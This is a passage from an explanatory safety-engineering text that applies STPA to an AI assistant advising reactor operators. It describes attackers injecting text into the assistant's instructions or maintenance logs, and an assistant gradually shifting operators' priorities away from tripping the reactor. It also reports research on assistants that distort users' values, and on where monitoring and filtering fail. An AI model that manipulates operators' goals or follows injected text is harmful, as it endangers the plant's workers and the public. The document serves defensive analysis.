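Changing a software controller's goals or decision rules would mean tampering with its code, but an attacker could change an operator's by getting the assistant to send the right sentence. The attacker might alter the assistant's standing instructions, corrupt a software update, or insert text in a maintenance log that the assistant reads and repeats. None of these requires access to the reactor's controls, so a plant that had isolated its control system might still be exposed.

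Such an attacker might well prefer to change a goal or a rule. An engineer can check a false temperature reading against the other sensors, but an instruction like "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" conflicts with no sensor and looks like ordinary caution. The attacker could also send it weeks before the reactor overheats, when nobody has a reason to be suspicious.

The handbook has similar questions for information and control actions, such as whether an adversary could inject, fake, alter or intercept them. The analyst should ask these too, because an attacker could block a genuine message as well as plant a false one. If the assistant's notice that the fire is out never reaches the operator, the operator will keep giving the fire priority.

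*STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), written for the Finnish research institute VTT, describes an extension of STPA in which the analyst labels each causal factor as accidental or intentional. The label would be useful here because the two cases may need different constraints. Forbidding the assistant to add conditions to the trip rule covers both cases, but an attack also needs a constraint on who can edit what the assistant reads.

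### What the search covers, and what it can miss

An assistant could discourage a trip with many different messages, such as "Let's see this one through", "The customer is counting on us" or "You've had a perfect record this month". The analyst can account for these without thinking of each one, by asking what goal could explain an operator's failure to trip. There are a few answers, such as finishing the batch or protecting a record, and each covers every message that would promote that goal.

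The handbook describes this as working backward from the UCA. Thomas prefers to call his version a top-down search because it starts with the four broad scenarios and adds detail only where the analyst needs it. In both versions, the number of questions depends on the number of control actions and parts of the controller, not on the assistant's vocabulary.

The search depends on someone having listed the operator's unsafe control action (UCA). If the analyst leaves the plant's emergency coolant valve off the diagram, a message that delays its use won't appear in any scenario. Likewise, if the operator is the only person on the diagram, the analysis will miss a message from the assistant that persuades a technician to postpone a repair.

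Gradual influence is harder to find. An AI might praise production slightly in each of thirty messages, and no single message would explain why the operator did not initiate a trip. An analyst who asks what the operator is trying to achieve could still find the changed goal, but a constraint on individual messages might not prevent the change.

The analyst may also give too little thought to goals, even with a prompt for them. Berger's guide analyses an autonomous vehicle on an industrial site. Its table of loss scenarios has one entry for the human remote operator, who doesn't realise what a command will do, and the resulting requirement is proper training. The table is only a selection, but its one explanation for human error is again a gap in knowledge. Harrington blames a lack of expertise more generally, arguing that engineers often think they can spot problems in how people use a system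 because they are people themselves, but that experience has shown otherwise.

Even a small analysis, with four kinds of control action for the assistant, four types of UCA and four classes of scenario, gives the analyst 64 combinations to consider before adding any detail, and some will produce several scenarios. Berger warns that STPA can yield hundreds or thousands of results with no built-in way to rank them.

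The guide suggests scoring each UCA and scenario. For a UCA, the analyst multiplies three scores from 1 to 5, for severity, how little time there is to respond, and how little the analyst knows about the UCA. For a scenario, the analyst multiplies the UCA's score by two more, for the scenario's likelihood and how little the analyst knows about it.

Suppose the missing trip scores 5 for severity, 4 for time and 2 for knowledge, which multiply to give 40. A false sensor message might then score 3 for likelihood and 2 for knowledge, bringing the total to 240. A changed priority might be equally likely but much less well understood, so it scores 5 for knowledge and totals 600. It ranks higher only because the analyst knows less about it, which is a sensible reason to investigate it first but doesn't show that it is more dangerous. The scores are also rough judgements, and multiplying them makes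 them look more exact than they are. Berger found that scoring shifted the work towards estimating numbers and didn't reduce it, though the ranking helped later when engineers turned the results into requirements.

### Would another analyst agree?

Before relying on a table like the one above, the plant should check whether another analyst would have filled in the same elements. Suppose two analysts independently sort 50 invented messages into those that change a belief and those that change something else, and they agree on 40. This is 80% agreement, which sounds good. But if each analyst puts half of the messages in each group, they would agree on about half of them by chance, even if they hadn't read any. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

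kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the analysts agree on 80% of the messages and would agree on 50% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only 50 messages, the 95% confidence interval would be wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

The ten disagreements are more useful than the score. If most of them involve messages such as "Trips are rarely needed", the analysts probably need a rule for mixed messages, such as one that allows more than one label.

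The analysts could agree closely and still be wrong. Two people with the same training may make the same mistakes, and both are judging how an operator would take a message without having asked any operators. Testing a few of the messages on operators in a simulator would be a better check.

### How well tested is the method?

Thomas (2024) writes in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* that his scenario method has been tested for eight years. He says it has found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems that had already been certified, and safety problems in nuclear plant controls that the licensing process had missed. In online software, he says, it found flaws about a week before the large outages they would have caused.

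He also claims the method handles very complex systems better than earlier attempts at STPA, produces less repetition, and makes it clearer when an analysis is finished. Its extra rules make it slower to teach. He is unsure whether it also takes longer to carry out, and says it took less time in some cases.

Thomas is making these claims about a method he developed. Any careful second look at a complex system might find new problems, and he doesn't say how many the older process would have found with the same people and time. Harrington's thesis isn't fully independent support either, since it comes from Leveson's research group at MIT. It applies the human-factors version to a single case, the safety of over-the-counter medical tests in the United States.

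None of the projects Thomas lists is described as involving an assistant that advises an operator by text. A fair trial for such an assistant would have two groups of analysts study the same plant, one using the handbook's guidance and the other using Thomas's questions, and count how many goal-changing and rule-changing messages each group anticipated. Analysts who can't wait for such a trial could still ask the plant's operators the Class 1 question, which Thomas considers enough for some early designs.

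## How could a change be noticed in use, and what would prevent it?

Once the plant is running, analysts can read real messages and test real operators. But they may learn little from the operators' routine work, because a changed priority seldom shows until the reactor overheats. To notice the change in time, analysts have to simulate dangerous situations and measure the operators' beliefs, priorities and decision rules separately.

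### Testing what the operator knows

Beliefs are the easiest of the three to measure. Researchers use the term "situation awareness" for what a person notices, understands and expects to happen next, which covers much of what STPA calls the process model. A common way to measure it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the researcher Mica Endsley devised. A trainer runs a simulation, freezes it at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. At the reactor, the questions might include these:

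- What is the temperature, and is it rising?
- Will it pass the limit in the next ten minutes?
- Is anybody else about to trip the reactor?

The trainer compares the answers with the simulator's records. If an operator answers correctly and then leaves a hot reactor running, a false belief about what the trainer asked isn't the reason. The trainer can learn much of what the correction test would show this way, without telling the operator anything. The questions might still draw attention to the temperature, so the trainer should ask about many other things too.

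*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) examined 152 studies in which awareness should have differed between two conditions. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. Another technique, which leaves the displays visible while the operator answers, detected the difference in 64% of the studies that used that technique.

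Endsley was assessing her own method, but others also favour it. Salmon and colleagues, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, compared three methods and found that only scores from freezing the task and testing recall correlated with performance. The three sets of scores didn't correlate with each other, so a plant can't assume that a questionnaire about operators' own awareness can replace the recall test. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as current best practice, although the evidence it found on the technique's reliability was inconsistent.

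However, awareness only weakly predicts performance. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Skill and measurement error may explain part of the rest. People who understand a situation equally well may also have different goals or follow different decision rules, which SAGAT doesn't measure.

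### Asking what the operator wants

The plant could measure priorities by asking operators to rank goals such as preventing injuries, finishing the batch and avoiding trips, then comparing their rankings with its record of intended goals. But nearly all operators would rank preventing injuries first, because they know it is the right answer.

A forced comparison is harder to answer from the training manual. The trainer describes two finished shifts and asks which went better. In the first, the operator tripped the reactor at the first alarm, which turned out to be false, and lost the batch. In the second, the operator waited, the temperature stayed above the limit for three minutes, and the batch survived. By the plant's definition of success, the first shift was better. An operator who has accepted "A good shift is one without a trip" may choose the second.

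Even these answers need checking against behaviour. The people who read ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem misjudged how much it had affected them, and in the petition experiments, effects on attitudes didn't predict effects on actions. An odd ranking is a good reason to test an operator further in the simulator, but a correct one is only weak evidence that the operator's goals and decision rules haven't changed.

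### Working out priorities from decisions

Judgement analysis estimates what matters to people from their decisions, without asking them. Researchers have used it on doctors and nurses, among others. Each person decides many cases described by the same few pieces of information, called cues, and a regression estimates how strongly each cue affects the decision. For the reactor, the model might be:

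log-odds of a trip = *a* + *b* × degrees above the limit + *c* × number of alarms + *d* × hours of work in the batch

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the operator trips the reactor. Suppose *b* is 0.5, and *d* was zero before the assistant arrived but is now −0.25. Ten hours of work in the batch now lower the log-odds by 2.5, so the reactor would have to be five degrees hotter for the operator to be as likely to trip it as at the start of the batch.

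Different messages should change different weights. "Finishing this batch comes first tonight" should make *d* negative, and "Wait for a second alarm before tripping" should increase *c*. If the cases list each sensor's reading separately, an operator who distrusts sensor 4 should give its reading less weight. But "A good shift is one without a trip" and a belief that runaways are rare both lower *a*, because each makes the operator less willing to trip in every case.

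In the study protocol *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, researchers plan to model physicians' probability estimates separately from their treatment decisions. A trainer could try to separate these two explanations in the same way, by asking for the chance of a runaway in each case and modelling the answers separately from the decisions to trip. According to the protocol, though, such a model can predict a physician's judgements without showing what the physician was thinking.

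Judgement analysis can detect a change in what people are judging. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Irish general practitioners assessed patients with chronic back pain for the severity of their case and their risk of future disability. They gave current pain and mobility more weight when judging severity, and the patient's motivation more weight when judging risk. These doctors knew they were answering two different questions, but an operator might not notice that a message had changed the question.

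The method needs many cases. In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* (Yang, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), 97 nurses and student nurses used five cues, such as breathing rate and blood pressure, to judge whether patients were at risk of sudden deterioration. They assessed 25 cases, five of them repeats. A rule of thumb is five to ten cases per cue, but 25 were too few here, partly because several cues were so strongly correlated that the regression couldn't separate their effects. To estimate the weights, the researchers had to leave out the patient's level of consciousness.

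Temperature and pressure in a reactor would cause the same difficulty if they usually rise together. A trainer could invent cases in which they don't, but operators might find those cases strange and treat them differently.

The nurses judged every case on paper and then, about a week later, with a computerised mannequin. Their judgements correlated with the real patients' outcomes at 0.55 on paper and 0.50 with the mannequin. A plant that tested operators on paper in January and in a simulator in June might therefore mistake the effect of the format for a change in the operators.

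### Repeating the same cases

To follow operators over time, the plant can give them a fixed set of cases every few months. In the earlier simulator example, the operator tripped the reactor in 84% of dangerous trials before reading the messages and in 50% afterwards. The number of cases needed in each period to detect such a fall is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

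Here p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions, 0.84 and 0.50, and p̄ is their average, 0.67. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 in the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, and matches the operator's original 84% only by coincidence. The calculation is:

n = (1.96 × 0.665 + 0.84 × 0.620)² / 0.34² ≈ 28.8

The plant therefore needs about 29 dangerous cases before the messages and 29 after. Detecting a smaller fall, from 84% to 74%, would take about 260 cases in each period. That is impractical for one operator, but the plant could combine results from many operators.

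The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Putting one operator through 29 nearly identical emergencies in an afternoon would provide less information than 29 independent cases. An operator who recognises an old case may also repeat the old answer, so the trainer should change the order and the incidental details. As in the earlier simulator tests, the plant needs safe cases and a comparison group that doesn't use the assistant.

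Some inconsistency is normal. In Yang and colleagues' study, nurses' answers to the five repeated cases correlated at 0.78 on paper and 0.74 with the mannequin, where 1 would be perfect consistency. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, 12 independent monthly tests of an operator who hadn't changed would have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

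### Reading the message log

A reviewer who reads the assistant's messages may find a dangerous one before anybody acts on it. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude and found that when the AI might distort a value judgement, users had almost always asked for its verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answer. The reviewer should therefore read operators' questions as well as the assistant's replies. An operator who keeps asking whether it's all right to hold off a trip is inviting the assistant to set a priority.

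Conversations that might distort beliefs usually got worse as they went on, while most of those involving value judgements stayed about the same. A reviewer who searched only for escalation could therefore find false beliefs but miss changed goals.

An automated filter could reduce the number of messages a reviewer has to read, but it would produce many false alarms if goal-changing messages were rare. Suppose 10 messages in 1,000 change goals, and the filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reviewer would receive 9 real cases and about 50 false alarms. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in five out of six flagged messages may start approving them without much thought.

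Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't see how one user changed over several weeks. An operator's priorities might change over a similar period.

### Slow drift

Suppose the assistant often adds a friendly remark about keeping production going, and each remark makes a trip feel 3% more costly to the operator. In the earlier example, a trip cost 1 and leaving the reactor running had an expected cost of 2. The operator still trips the reactor after 23 remarks, when a trip feels like a cost of 1.97, but leaves it running after 24, when a trip feels like a cost of 2.03.

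The last remark is no worse than the others, and a reviewer who read them one at a time might approve them all. A test that compared each month only with the previous one could also miss the drift, so the plant should compare operators with a fixed baseline. The 3% figure is invented, and in practice the effect of each remark might fade before the next one arrived.

The handbook describes a broader way to watch for drift, called assumption-based leading indicators. A leading indicator is a sign of growing risk that appears before an accident. Many companies use general indicators, such as maintenance backlogs, but Leveson and Thomas say these haven't proved particularly effective. They recommend monitoring the assumptions that an organisation's own safety controls depend on, an idea that the research organisation RAND developed for US Army planning in the late 1980s.

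In the Überlingen collision, for example, the system for preventing collisions relied on three assumptions: two air traffic controllers would be on duty, pilots would follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with a controller's, and airlines would train them to do so. But the Zurich centre had for some time had fewer than two controllers on duty at night, and the airline involved had long not provided that training. Checking either the staffing or the training assumption could have given a warning before the accident.

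Leveson and Thomas recommend recording how and when to check each assumption, and what to do if it's false. For the reactor, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Check | Response if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Operators trip at the first alarm above the limit | Fixed simulator cases every three months | Retrain the operators and find out where the other rule came from |
| The assistant doesn't set priorities | A weekly sample of messages, and test questions after each software update | Suspend its advice and restate the plant's priorities |
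| Temporary priorities end when the reason for them ends | A review of current orders at each shift change | The shift manager withdraws the order |

A software update is a "signpost", an event that should trigger a check. Recording the update's date can also help later in working out what caused a change. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations on which users left feedback, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They couldn't tell whether this was because of a change in the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving feedback.

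Leveson and Thomas warn that managers tend to explain away unwelcome signs. They advise planning the response in advance and, where necessary, having people outside the project do the monitoring. This arrangement can also weaken over time. NASA set up an independent technical authority after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, but the handbook cites government auditors who found that its independence had since deteriorated.

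### Which safeguards repair what?

Once a change has been found, better displays and corrected data can fix an operator's false belief but may not restore a changed priority. The plant therefore also needs safeguards for goals and rules, or a safeguard that works regardless of what the operator wants.

| Safeguard | What it can repair or stop | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better displays and corrected data | False beliefs about the reactor | Changed goals and rules | Equipment, and more information to monitor |
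| One named role may change priorities | Unauthorised priorities that operators recognise | Bad priorities from the person in that role | Delay when that person is unavailable |
| A separate channel for changes | Orders presented as ordinary advice | Hints and praise in chat | Another screen to check |
| Expiry times | Temporary priorities that last too long | Habits that operators have formed | A valid priority may lapse during an emergency |
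| Limits on what the assistant may recommend | Explicit goals, rules and instructions | Implied ones | Loss of useful tips |
| Confirmation by a second person | One person's changed belief, goal or rule | A change that both people share | Time and staff |
| Automatic trip | The hazard when the operator doesn't trip | A trip system that someone has disabled | Unnecessary trips, including some during emergencies |

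In their experiments with AI assistants, Sabour, Hackenburg and their colleagues measured how much the messages affected people. They didn't test whether an expiry time, a separate channel or a second person's approval would have prevented the effect, so their results can't show which of these works best.

Giving one role sole authority to reorder the plant's priorities would make it clear that the assistant can't, but it wouldn't protect operators from the person in that role. Mason outranked Lund at Thiokol, and the operations manager who wanted the ferries to leave early had authority over the staff he was writing to. A plant manager might also consult the same assistant before issuing an order. Leveson and Thomas suggest an independent technical authority for safety-critical decisions, which could help if its members don't answer to whoever is responsible for production.

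A separate channel lets operators see which changes are authorized. If genuine changes appear only on a signed order screen, operators can learn to disregard any new priority that appears in chat. An attacker would then have to get into both systems to make a false order look genuine. But "The customer is counting on us" doesn't look like an order, so an operator might accept the priority it implies without thinking to check the order screen.

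Expiry times suit orders such as the fire priority. But if the order expired automatically after two hours while the fire was still burning, an operator might start an optional shutdown and cut off steam to the fire pumps. A safer design would warn the shift manager before the order expired and require a decision to renew or withdraw it. That adds work at a bad time, but it is safer than giving the order no expiry time.

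Limits on the assistant would prevent many of these messages, but a ban on all rules of thumb would also block useful ones, such as the software's tip about the server in the kitchen game. A process safety engineer could instead approve useful tips in advance, but this would take time, and the engineer would need to consider when each tip stops being safe.

The plant also shouldn't rely on the developer's training to keep the assistant within those limits. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during an assistant's training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with more potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Labelling messages as coming from an AI may not help much either, because the label made almost no difference in the trolley problem experiment.

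The US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI connected to systems that control physical equipment. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the agencies emphasise training staff to interpret AI outputs and not to rely on them too much. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal told SC Media that the guidance also encourages caution about putting language models first in safety decisions. The advice is sensible, but it isn't experimental evidence that the training would protect an operator's priorities.

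Confirmation by a second person works best if that person hasn't read the same messages. On the Deepwater Horizon, both of BP's managers heard the bladder-effect explanation, so having two of them offered less protection than it might have. An operator should be able to trip the reactor alone, because needing a colleague's agreement could cause the delay the safeguard was meant to prevent. The operator should need agreement only to keep running above the limit, and the reactor should trip automatically if no answer comes in time.

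An automatic trip is the only safeguard in the table that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Leveson and Thomas class shutdown systems as hedging actions, which prepare for the possibility that other controls will fail. The reactor's trip system should have its own sensors and a fixed limit that neither the operator nor the assistant can change. It can still trip the reactor unnecessarily, and during a fire even a correct trip would stop the steam that powers the pumps. The plant would need another power source for them, or a carefully designed exception to the trip.

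People can also disable an automatic trip. Leveson and Thomas note that operators may turn off safety devices to work more efficiently, and "A good shift is one without a trip" gives them another reason to do so. An assistant could also influence the technicians who maintain the automatic system, so the plant should apply the same controls on priorities to them and regularly test that the system works.
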